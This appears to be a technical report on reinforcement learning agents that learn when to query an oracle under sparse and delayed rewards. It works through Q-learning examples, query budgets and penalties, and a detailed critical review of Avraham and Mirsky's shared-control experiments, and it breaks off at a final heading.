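# Learning when to ask an oracle for help in reinforcement learning with sparse and delayed rewards

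## The decision to ask and why late rewards make it hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program called the agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each step the agent observes a state (a board position, a robot's location, the text of a half-finished task), takes an action and receives a reward. The action also influences the next state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Many tasks are divided into episodes, which are attempts with a beginning and an end, such as one game or one delivery. The agent begins training without information about how its actions change the state or what earns rewards.

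An oracle is any source an agent can consult for an answer, such as a person, an already trained policy, or a larger and more expensive model. Oracles make mistakes, and querying them usually uses a person's time or computation. So at every step the agent has to decide whether to query the oracle or act alone, as well as which action to choose. A designer can set a fixed rule for when to ask, or the agent can learn when to ask from the same rewards it uses to learn the task, so that nobody has to guess in advance which states warrant a query. Learning this is hard because a query uses time or computation immediately, while its benefit may appear only at the end of the episode or in a later one, mixed with the effects of the agent's other actions.

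### Q-learning and exploration

An agent tries to maximise the sum of its future rewards, usually multiplying each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay. A reward of 1 due in ten steps is then worth γ¹⁰. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, gives two interpretations of discounting. The first is that rewards earn interest, so a late reward is worth less today. The second is that the process ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, after which the agent earns nothing.

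Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one entry for every state s and action a. The entry is the Q-value, Q(s, a): the estimated total future reward of taking a in s and acting well afterwards. After each step the agent corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The term in brackets is the difference between the old estimate and a new one computed from the reward and the highest current value estimate for the next state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the agent moves the old estimate toward the new one.

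An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value could settle on the first approach that worked and never find a better one. The most common remedy, according to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), is epsilon-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks an action uniformly at random with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest Q-value. When the table covers every state, Q-learning converges to the correct values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate declines on a suitable schedule.

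### Two ways to model asking

The simplest way to let a Q-learner ask for help is to add asking as an action. Dai's thesis briefly describes such a "special query action", which returns the expert's best action for the current state, and compares the setting to one in Jeffery Clouse's 1996 thesis. The Q-table gets an extra column, Q(s, ask), whose values include a negative reward for querying.

The alternative is to separate the decision to ask from the choice of action. An acting policy chooses among the ordinary actions, and a query policy chooses whether to ask or act. In *Ask-AC* (2022), a binary classifier makes the second choice, between "ask" and "execute". *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) uses the same structure. At each step the agent chooses an action and a number q, which is 1 if it queries the mentor and 0 if it does not, and it sees the mentor's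 action only when q is 1.

In either design, an agent that compares asking and acting by their Q-values asks when Q(s, ask) exceeds Q(s, act). With a single table, Q(s, act) is the highest value among the ordinary actions, whereas with a separate query policy it is the value of letting the current, imperfect acting policy choose the action at this step.

If the agent carries out whatever action the oracle names, the true value of asking is the value of that action minus the query penalty. No action is worth more than the best one, so an agent with exact Q-values would never ask if the penalty were positive. Asking is worthwhile only when the oracle's action is better than the agent's own choice by more than the penalty. This happens while the agent is still learning, and it continues if the oracle knows something that the agent's state leaves out or can do something the agent cannot. As the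 agent's acting policy improves, the value of asking falls, so estimates from earlier episodes overstate it. *Ask-AC* warns that an agent free to ask may rely on its advisor so much that it never learns its own policy.

Dai had a different objection, which was that assuming an expert who knows the optimal action in every state seemed too strong because it leaves so little for reinforcement learning to do. Dai's thesis instead used potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing which policies are best. Most real oracles are weaker than the one Dai rejected, and they help in different ways. Some name an action, and some give guidance, such as a hint or an intermediate goal, which the agent still has to turn into actions. Others act in the agent's place. In *Should artificial agents ask for help in human-robot collaborative problem-solving?* (2020), an expert plays the turn for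 a Q-learner whenever the learner's best value falls below a set threshold. The learner called on the expert often during about the first ten episodes, then lost some efficiency as it began to play for itself. It still did much better than a learner without help, but hardly better than one whose expert stepped in on a fixed pattern. The study attributes this small advantage over the fixed pattern to its crude trigger.

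An oracle can also return the reward itself. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent chooses at each step both an action and whether to observe the resulting reward. Each observation has a query cost, and the agent tries to maximize total reward minus total query cost. When the query cost is high, the problem is very different from ordinary reinforcement learning, because the agent often cannot tell how well it is doing.

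### A lock with three choices

For example, suppose a lock opens after three correct choices in a row, each from three options. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise, and gets no sign of a mistake before the third choice. The state is the list of choices made so far. Only one of the 27 possible sequences works, so an agent choosing at random opens the lock once in 27 episodes on average. An agent with a reliable oracle can ask three times and open it in the first episode.

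The value of the oracle's answers depends on how well the agent would search without them. Without the oracle, a learner that keeps repeating its first winning sequence gets its first win in episode 27, on average, so it misses 26 wins that the asking agent collects. Asking is worthwhile if the total penalty for three queries is less than 26 wins, or about 8.7 wins per query. A learner that also never repeats a failed sequence gets its first win in episode 14, on average. It misses only 13 wins, so the limit falls to about 4.3 wins per query.

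The three queries also differ in value. If the agent also remembers single answers, one query about the first choice cuts the search from 27 sequences to 9 and saves 18 wins. A second query saves 6 more and a third saves 2. If each query carries a penalty of 8 wins, asking all three still gives a net gain of 2 wins, but asking once and then searching alone gives a net gain of 10.

### How slowly a win travels back

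Q-learning does not store whole sequences. It corrects one entry at a time, using the value on record for the next state, and this makes it slower than the learner just described. Fill the table with zeros, set the learning rate to 0.5 and the discount to 0.9, and follow the entries for the three correct choices from one win to the next:

| Wins so far | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
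|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| In the limit | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

The first win changes only the Q-value of the last choice, because when the agent updated the first two choices, the best value in the next state was still zero. Each further win carries the reward back by one state. After one win, the agent still guesses at the first two choices and opens the lock one time in nine. After two wins, it opens the lock one time in three. Only after the third win does the right choice have the highest Q-value at every step. With no random exploration and ties broken at random, reaching the third win takes 27 + 9 + 3 = 39 episodes on average.

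An oracle shortens this too, but three queries are no longer enough. The agent has to ask three times in the first episode, twice in the second and once in the third. These six queries save 36 wins, so asking breaks even at 6 wins per query. Methods that pass a reward back over several steps at once can credit all three choices after one success, but their estimates are noisier.

All this assumes that the agent credits the choice the oracle named, so that it can later make that choice unaided. Late reward causes more trouble if the agent credits only the act of asking. If each query carries a penalty of 0.1 and the agent happens to ask at all three choices in its first episode and wins, the entry for asking at the third choice rises to 0.45. The entries for asking at the first two choices fall to −0.05, below the zeros of the untried options, because the agent has so far received only the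 penalty there. A greedy agent will now avoid asking at the start, although asking at every choice would give a discounted return of 0.54 from there, compared with about 0.03 for random play. Exploration hardly helps, because with ε at 0.1 and four options, the agent asks at the first choice in only one episode out of 40.

The underlying problem is credit assignment, which means working out which earlier decisions deserve credit for a result. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists delayed rewards and sparse rewards as separate difficulties. A delayed reward arrives long after the action that earned it, when the action's influence is hard to detect. A sparse reward is zero in almost all states, so most attempts teach the agent little. The lock's reward is both delayed and sparse. *SpikeCredit* (2026) adds that when the agent sees only the final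 outcome, many different explanations of how each step contributed fit it equally well. Queries add to the possible explanations. An agent that asked at every step and won cannot tell from that episode which questions it needed to ask.

### Discounting and early questions

Discounting can stop an agent from asking early even when every estimate is correct. Suppose a query raises the chance of success by 0.3, and the reward for success, worth 1, comes ten steps later. At a discount of 0.9 per step, the gain is worth 0.3 × 0.35, or about 0.10, at the moment of asking. The penalty for asking applies immediately, so it is not discounted, and if it is 0.15, the agent does not ask. The same query would be worth 0.14 seven steps before the reward and 0.16 six steps before it, so the agent asks only when the reward is at most six steps away.

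Whether declining is a mistake depends on what the discount represents. If the episode really has a 0.1 probability of ending at each step, a benefit ten steps away is worth only 0.10, and the agent is right to decline. But designers often choose a low discount factor because it makes learning faster or more stable. The agent then declines a query worth twice the penalty for asking, for a reason unrelated to the task. With a discount factor of 0.99, the query would be worth 0.27 and the agent would ask. The distortion is worst in long tasks, where an early mistake can ruin everything after it. In the lock, for example, no later answer can save the episode after a wrong first choice.

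### Asking to learn and asking to finish

The 26 wins in the lock example all come from later episodes. The agent makes its queries once and uses the answers from then on. Research on advice during training focuses on this lasting benefit. *Student-Initiated Action Advising via Advice Novelty* (2020), for instance, gives a learner a limited number of requests during training and compares the scores it reaches. An agent may also ask only to complete its current task. For example, a robot that doesn't know where it is can ask an expert for its location, but the answer may be of no use the next day. *Decision Making for Human-in-the-loop Robotic Agents via Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with this case.

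The two purposes put very different values on the same answer. For an agent that retains nothing, three queries raise the chance of opening the lock from 1/27 to 1, a gain of 0.96 wins. The break-even price is 0.32 wins per query, 27 times lower than for the learner that remembers. The order of the gains also reverses:

| Query | Future wins saved if the agent remembers | Added chance of winning this episode if it does not |
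|---|---|---|
| First | 18 | 0.07 |
| Second | 6 | 0.22 |
| Third | 2 | 0.67 |

When a task depends on three answers, an agent in training gains most from the first, because it removes most of the search. An agent that has finished training and only needs to complete the task gains little from one answer if it must still guess the other two. A penalty for asking that was tuned for training can therefore be badly wrong afterward.

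### Prices and budgets

Designers limit questions either by charging a query price or by setting a query budget, a fixed limit on their number. A Lagrange multiplier links the two. Suppose the agent should maximise its expected reward R while its expected number of queries N stays within a budget B. Lagrange's method replaces the limit with a charge λ for exceeding it, and the agent maximises

expected R − λ (expected N − B)

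The term λB is the same whatever the agent does, so the best policy for a given multiplier λ is the one the agent would choose if each query reduced its return by λ.

*CLAUSE* (2025), which applies the method to limits on search, delay and text length in question answering, describes the best multiplier λ as the gain from one more unit of budget, which economists call a shadow price. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) points out that the multiplier is zero if the budget covers even the policy that uses the most, because an extra unit then adds nothing. An algorithm can search for the best λ during training by raising it when the agent exceeds the budget and lowering it when the agent uses less than the budget.

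The lock fits this account for the learner that remembers. It asks once if the penalty for asking is between 6 and 18 wins, twice if it is between 2 and 6, and three times if it is below 2, so every budget can be produced by some penalty. The account fails for the agent whose only goal is to finish. That agent asks three times if the penalty is below 0.32 and never asks if it is above that, so no penalty makes it ask once or twice.

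The mismatch arises because a price corresponds to a budget that holds only on average. Bingham (2026), in *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition*, shows this for a program that buys medical test results before making a diagnosis. The price is the multiplier of a limit on expected cost, but the program has to respect a limit on every case. The average limit always allows at least as good a result, and Bingham bounds the difference. In the lock example, the difference is large. An agent limited to one query in each episode wins about 11 per cent of the time. If the limit is one query per episode on average, the agent can ask three times in a third of its episodes and not at all in the rest, and it wins 36 per cent of the time.

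The appropriate kind of limit depends on whom it is meant to protect. A limit on the average suits a company paying a monthly bill for a stronger model, but not a customer who was promised at most two interruptions. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) similarly notes that the standard theory limits expected cost, which does not directly ensure that any individual request stays within budget. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) folds its budgets into the reward through fixed multipliers. It notes that the result is only a candidate policy if strong duality fails, meaning that the problem with multipliers and the problem with budget limits have different optimal values. In that case, someone has to check separately that the policy stays within budget.

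Penalties for asking can also hinder learning. The robotics study compared its method, HULA, with an agent that was penalised for each expert call. In one environment the penalised agent never learned to finish the task with two calls, whatever penalty the experimenters tried, while HULA could work to different call budgets. The paper suggests that a high penalty alters the original rewards enough to hinder learning, but an all-or-nothing pattern like the lock's would produce the same result. The penalised agent needed an expert present during training, which is a burden if the expert is a person, but it could plan a route that relied on help it expected to receive. HULA trained without an expert and avoided uncertain states instead.

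### Rare rewards and late rewards compared

Rewards in the lock are both rare and late, which raises the question of which does more harm. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) answer this for a model simple enough to solve by hand. Their agent chases a target through a space of one or more dimensions by choosing a series of velocities. Its reward depends mainly on how close it ends up to the target, with a small penalty for effort. They call the reward spatially sparse when few actions earn much of it, which here means the target is small, and temporally sparse when it arrives only after a whole sequence of actions. The agent learns by REINFORCE, a method that adjusts the policy directly, without Q-values, by making actions more likely when high returns follow them.

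Spatial sparsity was the bottleneck. When the agent's typical endpoint is far from the target, it almost never hits the target and so gets very little signal for improving its policy. Learning time then grows exponentially with the square of the initial distance. By Vastola and Rajan's approximate formula, learning takes nearly ten thousand times as long when the agent starts six target widths away instead of four, where the width includes the spread of the agent's exploration. Learning time also grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions, but it did not grow with the number of time steps. Late reward only added a second, much milder phase, in which the agent had already learned to reach the target and straightened its path to save effort.

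The Q-learner in the lock fits this pattern. It takes 27 of its 39 episodes to find the first win and only 12 to carry the reward back. In a longer lock with three options per choice, each added choice triples the waiting time for the first win, while carrying the reward back never adds more than half of that time. But the lock also shows how the model is easier than many real tasks. Adding time steps to the pursuit task does not make the target smaller, whereas adding choices to the lock makes success rarer because every choice must be right.

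Vastola and Rajan found that the exponential slowdown is avoidable. If the agent explores widely while far from the target and narrows its exploration as it approaches, learning time grows only with the cube of the initial distance, although more dimensions still slow learning. Strong variation in the task between episodes can have a similar effect without deliberate design. Both keep the chance of a hit from becoming tiny. Their model has no oracle, but a good answer from one would do the same more directly. This suggests that queries help most before the first successes, when the agent also has the least evidence that asking helps.

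It is uncertain how far the result carries over to an agent that can ask for help. The authors claim it only for their model, in which the policy is linear, each time step has its own parameters, and the agent's actions don't affect how the target moves. The agent in that model also commits to its whole sequence of velocities in advance. An agent that can ask doesn't, because each answer changes which state it reaches next and therefore which questions are still worth asking.

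## A Q-learner that chooses between asking and acting in shared control

Avraham and Mirsky (2024), in *Shared Control with Black Box Agents using Oracle Queries*, trained a Q-learner to decide only whether to ask, while a separate neural network chooses the actions. They studied shared control, in which two agents operate one system together, such as a driver and the software of a semi-autonomous car. The software has no access to the driver's policy, so it has to learn from which joint actions work, although a cooperative driver could also answer questions.

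Avraham and Mirsky posted the paper in October 2024 and presented a peer-reviewed version at an IEEE conference in June 2025. It is a small, early example of learning when to ask, and its largest task has 56 states. The tasks are simple enough that a reader can work out by hand what a good answer is worth, and so check the results closely.

### The controller and the black box

The learning agent is called the controller. The state of the shared system combines the controller's own state, which it can see, and the black box's state, which it cannot. At each step, the controller and the black box each choose an action, and an operation protocol determines the combined effect. In the car, for example, the driver chooses to change lanes or stay, and the software chooses to allow or restrict. If the software restricts, the car stays in its lane even if the driver chose to change lanes.

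Most of the experiments use automata, small diagrams of states joined by arrows labelled a, b or c. The controller moves through one automaton and the black box through another. At each step the controller chooses a letter that its current state allows. If the black box's state also allows that letter, both follow it and the step succeeds. Otherwise the controller stays where it is, the black box makes its own move, and the step fails. The failure rate is the percentage of steps that fail.

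Iosti, Peled and colleagues (2020) designed the acting policy in *Synthesizing Control for a System with Black Box Environment*. It is a recurrent neural network that learns to minimise failed steps. A recurrent network carries information forward from earlier steps, which the controller needs because the history of successes and failures is its only evidence about the black box's state. In the automata, the network has three outputs, one for each letter, which it converts into probabilities. The controller picks a letter according to these probabilities, and the network then adjusts them based on whether the step succeeded.

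The query policy is a Q-table with two entries for each visible state of the controller, one for asking and one for letting the network act. If the controller asks, it uses the oracle's answer in place of the network's choice. The table is trained by standard Q-learning with a learning rate of 0.5, a discount of 0.9 and an epsilon of 0.05. A successful step earns a reward of 50 and a failed step earns −0.3. To encourage long streaks, the controller receives another 50 whenever the last five steps have all succeeded, so the fifth success in a row and each further success in the streak earn 100.

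These rewards include no penalty for asking. Avraham and Mirsky assume that questions are a burden, but they don't quantify that burden because it depends on the application. The rewards therefore don't train the Q-learner to limit its questions, and it should ask wherever it estimates that the oracle will do even slightly better than the network.

### A teacher and an expert

Avraham and Mirsky define an oracle as a function that takes the full joint state, including the hidden part, and returns one or more actions. They compare two oracles, a teacher and an expert. The teacher uses information about the whole system to select the controller's action with the best potential return over the entire run, even if that action fails immediately. The expert uses only information about the black box's side and selects the action that will bring the black box the highest reward at the next step.

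Both oracles answer truthfully, but the expert's answer can still mislead the controller because it covers only how to match the black box now, and doing that may ruin the rest of the run.

### Asking when the network is unsure

The Q-learner competes with two rules that don't learn the value of asking. They ask when the network seems unsure of what to do. The entropy rule uses a standard measure of how evenly the network spreads its probabilities p over the available actions a in state s:

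H(s) = − Σ p(s, a) log p(s, a)

Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability. The controller estimates how much an answer would reduce the entropy, H(s) − H(s | query), and asks if the reduction exceeds 0.25. Since the answer isn't known beforehand, the estimate is an average over the possible answers, weighted by their likelihood under the network's own probabilities. The reduction can't exceed the entropy. With natural logarithms, a split of 93 to 7 between two actions has an entropy of about 0.25, so the controller stops asking by the time the split is that uneven.

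Under the utility rule, the controller follows the network if its chosen action has a probability above 0.95, and asks otherwise. Avraham and Mirsky tuned both thresholds by hand. They acknowledge that the entropy rule fails when the network has become confident in a wrong action, and that the utility rule can fail when an action's harm appears only several steps later.

### Three small automata

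Avraham and Mirsky took three automata from earlier work because sparse or delayed rewards make them hard to learn.

In Cases, the black box begins with a random move, b or c, while the controller can only play a, so the first step always fails. The random move affects success only later, when the controller has to choose between b and c itself and the right choice depends on the move it did not see. Knowing the random move from one run does not help in the next, so Avraham and Mirsky expected queries to help during testing but not during training.

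Strategy opens with the same hidden move. After one successful step, the controller reaches a junction where it can play b or c. The black box accepts one of these letters on the first step at the junction and only the other from the next step onward. The controller can only repeat whichever letter first succeeds there. If it matches the black box immediately, it succeeds once and then fails for the rest of the run. If it plays the other letter, it fails once and stays at the junction while the black box moves on. The same letter then succeeds at every later step.

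The Combination lock resembles the lock in the previous section but has two options for each choice, so there are 8 sequences instead of 27. The controller must play a, b, a and then c for the rest of the run. The black box accepts both a and b at each of the first three steps, so a wrong letter still counts as a success, but it leads to a dead end where c never works. The first failure comes at the fourth step, up to three steps after the mistake, and every later step fails too. Long-run success is sparse because only one of the 8 sequences leads to it.

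For each combination of task, oracle and rule, the network trained for 40 epochs, or rounds of training. In the automata these grew from 1 step to 19. Avraham and Mirsky ran each combination five times in training and five more times in testing. For comparison, they also tested a network with no oracle, a controller that acted at random, and two that always asked, one only in training and the other in testing as well. The table gives the average failure rate in per cent, followed by the spread between runs:

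| | Cases, teacher | Strategy, teacher | Strategy, expert | Lock, teacher | Lock, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oracle | 0.8 ± 0.0 | 47.1 ± 2.2 | 48.8 ± 6.7 | 98.3 ± 0.4 | 98.5 ± 0.0 |
| Random actions | 50.2 ± 0.5 | 48.3 ± 4.4 | 49.9 ± 3.0 | 86.9 ± 2.9 | 86.7 ± 2.9 |
| Always asks in training | 1.0 ± 0.6 | 53.3 ± 4.3 | 54.7 ± 6.2 | 0.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 3.5 |
| Always asks in training and testing | 0.8 ± 0.0 | 1.0 ± 0.0 | 99.0 ± 0.0 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 86.5 ± 5.0 |
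| Entropy rule | 0.7 ± 0.0 | 51.8 ± 3.6 | 51.4 ± 3.2 | 39.6 ± 53.8 | 86.3 ± 4.1 |
| Utility rule | 0.8 ± 0.0 | 52.6 ± 5.4 | 49.1 ± 5.5 | 1.0 ± 0.7 | 86.5 ± 5.1 |
| Q-learner, asks in training | 1.0 ± 0.6 | 50.2 ± 5.7 | 50.3 ± 4.6 | 9.0 ± 6.2 | 88.5 ± 5.3 |
| Q-learner, asks in training and testing | 0.8 ± 0.1 | 8.3 ± 17.9 | 56.0 ± 19.1 | 3.0 ± 4.6 | 87.0 ± 6.4 |

Cases turned out to be a poor test of whether asking helps. The network with no oracle fails less than 1 per cent of the time, and always asking the teacher gives the same failure rate, even in testing, where Avraham and Mirsky expected it to help. This is probably because one mistake shows which way the black box went, and a recurrent network can store that for the rest of the run.

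### Accepting a failure in Strategy

In Strategy, a network without help cannot do much better than 50 per cent. The black box's first move is random, and the history at the junction is one failure and then one success either way, so whichever letter the network prefers is right in about half of the runs. If a test lasts 200 steps, a run with the right letter has 2 failures, or 1 per cent, and a run with the wrong letter has 198, or 99 per cent. These are exactly the rates for always asking the teacher and always asking the expert.

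Asking in training cannot solve this problem, because the answer changes from run to run. The controller that always asks the oracle in training but not in testing fails 53 per cent of the time, no better than the network that never had an oracle. Avraham and Mirsky nevertheless list the Strategy task among those in which both forms of always asking improve accuracy.

The entropy and utility rules allowed questions during testing, but the controller asked none at the junction and failed about 52 per cent of the time. A network guessing between two letters should give each a probability of about one half, which would make the controller ask under either rule. For the utility rule not to trigger a question, the network must have given more than 95 per cent probability to a letter that was right only half the time. Both rules depend on the network's probabilities, which were inaccurate here.

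The Q-learner compares the rewards that follow asking with those that follow acting, including later rewards, without using those probabilities. If the run goes on indefinitely and the streak bonus is left out, choosing the teacher's letter at the junction earns −0.3 and then 50 at every later step, a discounted return of about 450. Matching the black box earns 50 and then −0.3 at every later step, a return of about 47. A network that picks the right letter half the time averages about 249, so asking the teacher returns roughly 200 more than acting alone. The deliberate failure gives a higher return than matching the black box if at least two more steps follow it.

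The Q-learner only has to learn that runs go better when the teacher chooses at the junction. The teacher supplies the losing move, so the Q-learner doesn't have to discover that a failure is necessary. In testing, its failure rate fell to 8.3 per cent when it could ask questions but was 50.2 per cent when it couldn't, so the whole gain came from asking during the test. The Q-table no longer changed during testing, so the controller had learned in training where it would need help.

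This is the paper's best evidence for a learned query policy, but the failure rate varied widely between runs. A failure rate cannot be negative, so a mean of 8.3 per cent with a standard deviation of 17.9 implies that at least one run failed at least about 40 per cent of the time. Most runs probably came close to the teacher's 1 per cent, while a few did not learn to ask reliably at the junction.

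One reason may be that the Q-table is indexed only by the controller's visible state. After the junction, a run that will succeed and one that will fail can pass through the same visible states, so they share table entries. The reward that flows back to the junction therefore mixes the two outcomes. If the agent happens to ask the teacher regularly, nearly all its runs succeed, which raises the shared entries and makes asking look even better. An agent that asks only occasionally gets a much less clear signal.

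It is also unclear how many runs the Q-learner's averages cover. Its entry for Cases with the expert, when it could ask only during training, is 2.64 ± 7.54. Five failure rates cannot produce those numbers, because the standard deviation of five non-negative values is at most about 2.24 times their mean. The entry either covers more than five tests or contains an error.

### The lock and confident mistakes

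In the lock, the network without an oracle fails 98.3 per cent of the time, which is worse than acting at random. A random controller finds the right sequence in one run out of eight. In the other seven, it succeeds for three steps and then fails for the rest of the run, a failure rate of 98.5 per cent over 200 steps. Its average failure rate is therefore about 86 per cent, close to the 87 per cent in the experiment. The trained network does worse because it settles on a wrong sequence and repeats it. Its first three steps succeed whichever letters it plays, so it gets no immediate feedback that any of them are wrong.

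The teacher fixes this during training. A controller that always asks in training fails only 0.2 per cent of the time when later tested alone, because the right sequence never changes and the network can memorise it. The lock is therefore the clearest case in these experiments of an answer that remains useful after the run in which the agent asked for it.

The utility rule did almost as well, with a failure rate of 1.0 per cent in the results table, although the paper's text gives 0.39. The Q-learner failed 9.0 per cent of the time when it could ask only in training and 3.0 per cent when it could also ask in testing. The entropy rule's failure rate averaged 39.6 per cent. Avraham and Mirsky report that each of its five tests ended at either 0 or 98.5 per cent, so the average is consistent with three runs at 0 and two at 98.5. In the runs that ended at 98.5 per cent, the network chose a wrong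 letter at the second step and reached the dead end.

Five runs per rule are too few to support Avraham and Mirsky's claim that the utility rule solves this problem. The utility rule's threshold of 95 per cent is close to the point at which the entropy rule stops asking, so the two rules may be about equally likely to let a wrong sequence through. If they are, and two of the ten runs go wrong, both will be runs of the entropy rule 22 per cent of the time.

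### An expert whose advice is harmful

The runs with the expert test whether the controller can learn not to rely on an oracle. The lock results do not support Avraham and Mirsky's conclusion that all three rules learned when not to use the expert, which they based on similar failure rates in every task. In the lock task, the black box accepts both a and b, so the expert has no basis for preferring the right one, and always following it fails about 86 or 87 per cent of the time, the same as acting at random. A controller that had learned to ignore the expert would have behaved like the network with no oracle and failed 98.5 per cent of the time. Under all three rules the rate was between 86 and 89 per cent, which suggests that the controllers kept using the expert's answers. The query counts also suggest this, since the controller often needed only a few questions with the teacher after the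 early epochs but went on asking the expert more often.

Strategy is a better test because the expert does harm there. At the junction, it always names the letter that works now but fails from then on. The network failed 99 per cent of the time when it always asked the expert in training and testing, compared with 49 per cent when it had no oracle. The failure rates under the entropy and utility rules were 51 and 49 per cent. But under these rules, the controller also asked nothing at the junction when the oracle was the teacher, whose advice would have saved the run. In both cases, it did not ask because the network was wrongly confident.

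The Q-learner failed 56.0 ± 19.1 per cent of the time when it could ask in testing, so it had clearly learned not to follow the expert everywhere. If following the expert at the junction gives the expert's failure rate of 99 per cent, and ignoring it gives the unaided network's 49 per cent, an average of 56 per cent corresponds to following the expert in about one run in seven. The spread is too wide to be sure of this, and a controller that ignored the expert at the junction could also have produced this result by bad luck.

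The rewards give the Q-learner some reason to keep asking. Following the expert at the junction always earns 50 at that step, while acting alone earns it only half the time. The penalty of −0.3 per failed step comes later, and it updates the same Q-table entries that successful runs do. In the earliest epochs, which last only a few steps, the agent never receives this penalty. Later research on advice during training has examined imperfect experts more directly.

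### Asking almost every time in Lunar Lander

Avraham and Mirsky tested the rules on a more natural task, Lunar Lander, a standard simulation in which a spacecraft has to land by firing its engines. The black box is the operator, who chooses the left, right or central engine or none. The controller decides whether to inject fuel, and no engine fires without it. Both see the same state (the lander's position, angle and velocities), so the teacher and the expert always agree, and the experiment uses only the teacher. Each episode has 200 steps.

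| | Failure rate (%) | Queries in 200 steps | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No oracle | 34.3 ± 0.8 | 0 | 212.3 ± 14.9 |
| Random actions | 50.5 ± 1.1 | 0 | −123.6 ± 20.3 |
| Always asks in training | 21.9 ± 6.9 | 200 | 205.1 ± 6.4 |
| Always asks in training and testing | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 200 | 213.1 ± 5.5 |
| Entropy rule | 27.5 ± 10.7 | 17.8 ± 10.4 | 206.2 ± 3.4 |
| Utility rule | 23.9 ± 10.9 | 19.7 ± 8.6 | 208.2 ± 6.4 |
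| Q-learner | 28.6 ± 12.0 | 189.7 ± 1.4 | 207.6 ± 2.8 |

The Q-learner asked 189.7 times in 200 steps, about ten times as often as the controllers using the other two rules. It had in effect learned to always ask. Its rewards should produce this behavior, because the teacher is never wrong and asking does not reduce the reward, so asking is at least as good as acting in every state. An agent that always asked except when epsilon-greedy exploration made it act alone would ask between 190 and 195 times, depending on whether an exploratory step can also select asking.

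A penalty for each query would have changed this. Without the streak bonus, a success is worth 50.3 more than a failure. With a penalty of 5, asking would raise the expected reward at that step only in states where the network fails at least 10 per cent of the time. The unaided network fails 34 per cent of the time on average, so a correct answer is worth about 17 at a typical step, and a much smaller penalty would have removed only the questions about states that the network already handled reliably.

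Controllers using Avraham and Mirsky's three rules failed 24 to 29 per cent of the time, against 0 for one that always asked in training and testing, though the paper describes these rates as very similar. The fair comparison is probably with the controller that always asked in training only, which failed 22 per cent of the time. The paper gives one Lunar Lander result for the Q-learner, a failure rate of 28.6 per cent, and does not specify whether it could ask in testing. A controller that got the teacher's answer in 95 per cent of test steps could fail in at most about 5 per cent of them, which suggests that the Q-learner was tested without questions. If so, the utility rule did well, coming within about two points of always asking in training with a tenth of the queries.

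Even the improvement over having no oracle is uncertain. If each average covers five runs, a spread of 11 or 12 points gives a standard error of about 5 points. Compared with the network with no oracle, the failure rate is 6 points lower with the Q-learner, 7 points lower with the entropy rule and 10 points lower with the utility rule. Only the utility rule's improvement is about twice the standard error, and the three rules differ from one another by less than one standard error.

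Avraham and Mirsky note that the total reward hardly differs with and without queries. The network earned 212 with no oracle and 213 with constant asking, although it failed in a third of its steps without the oracle and in none when it always asked. Most of the failures that the oracle prevented evidently did not matter much for the landing, so on this task even a small penalty per question would have outweighed the gain from asking.

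They conclude that the utility rule saves the most queries, while the Q-learner can reach much lower failure rates but asks many more questions, and that this trade-off holds in both the automata and Lunar Lander. However, the Q-learner had the lower failure rate in only one setting, Strategy with the teacher and with questions allowed in testing. In the lock with the teacher it failed more often than the utility rule, and in Lunar Lander it had the highest average failure rate of the three rules and asked by far the most questions. The Strategy result supports a narrower claim, that a Q-learner can find the state where it needs help when the missing information is hidden from the network and changes with every run, even if the help begins with a failure.

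As a next step, Avraham and Mirsky suggest replacing the recurrent network with a reinforcement learning algorithm that chooses between asking and the ordinary actions, which is the single-table design from the previous section. That would let the acting policy learn from delayed rewards too, which it must do in the lock. In Strategy, the agent would still have to ask, because training cannot reveal the black box's first move.

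## The bonus for five successes in a row

Avraham and Mirsky don't report what difference the streak bonus made. The calculations below are this report's own, based only on the three reward values (50 for a success, −0.3 for a failure, and another 50 when the last five steps have all succeeded) and the discount factor of 0.9.

### What a correct answer is worth

A controller in an unbroken run of successes earns 100 at every step, so its discounted future rewards total 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1000, compared with 500 without the bonus. The bonus can change which choices are best because it doubles the reward only for unbroken success, whereas doubling every reward would change no choices. One failure in such a run loses 50.3 at that step, plus the bonus for that step and the next four, which is worth another 205 after discounting. The total loss is therefore 255, compared with 50.3 without the bonus.

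For a less reliable controller, suppose each step succeeds independently with probability p. Five successes in a row then have probability p⁵, and the mean reward per step is

50p − 0.3(1 − p) + 50p⁵

The unaided network in Lunar Lander succeeded at 65.7 per cent of steps, which gives a reward of about 39 per step with the bonus, compared with 100 for perfect success. An oracle that removes every failure therefore adds about 61 per step with the bonus and 17 without it. The gain of 61 depends on how the failures are spaced. It would be about 34 if they all came in one block, because the network would already earn many bonuses, and about 67 if they were evenly spaced, because it would earn none.

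The bonus adds almost no reward for a controller that rarely succeeds. At p = 0.3, about one step in 400 completes a run of five successes, so the bonus adds only 0.12 per step. It is itself a sparse reward, so it doesn't help an agent find its first successes. It has the most effect when failures are already rare. Raising p from 0.95 to 1 increases the reward per step by 2.5 without the bonus and by 13.8 with it.

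### How a price would change the choice

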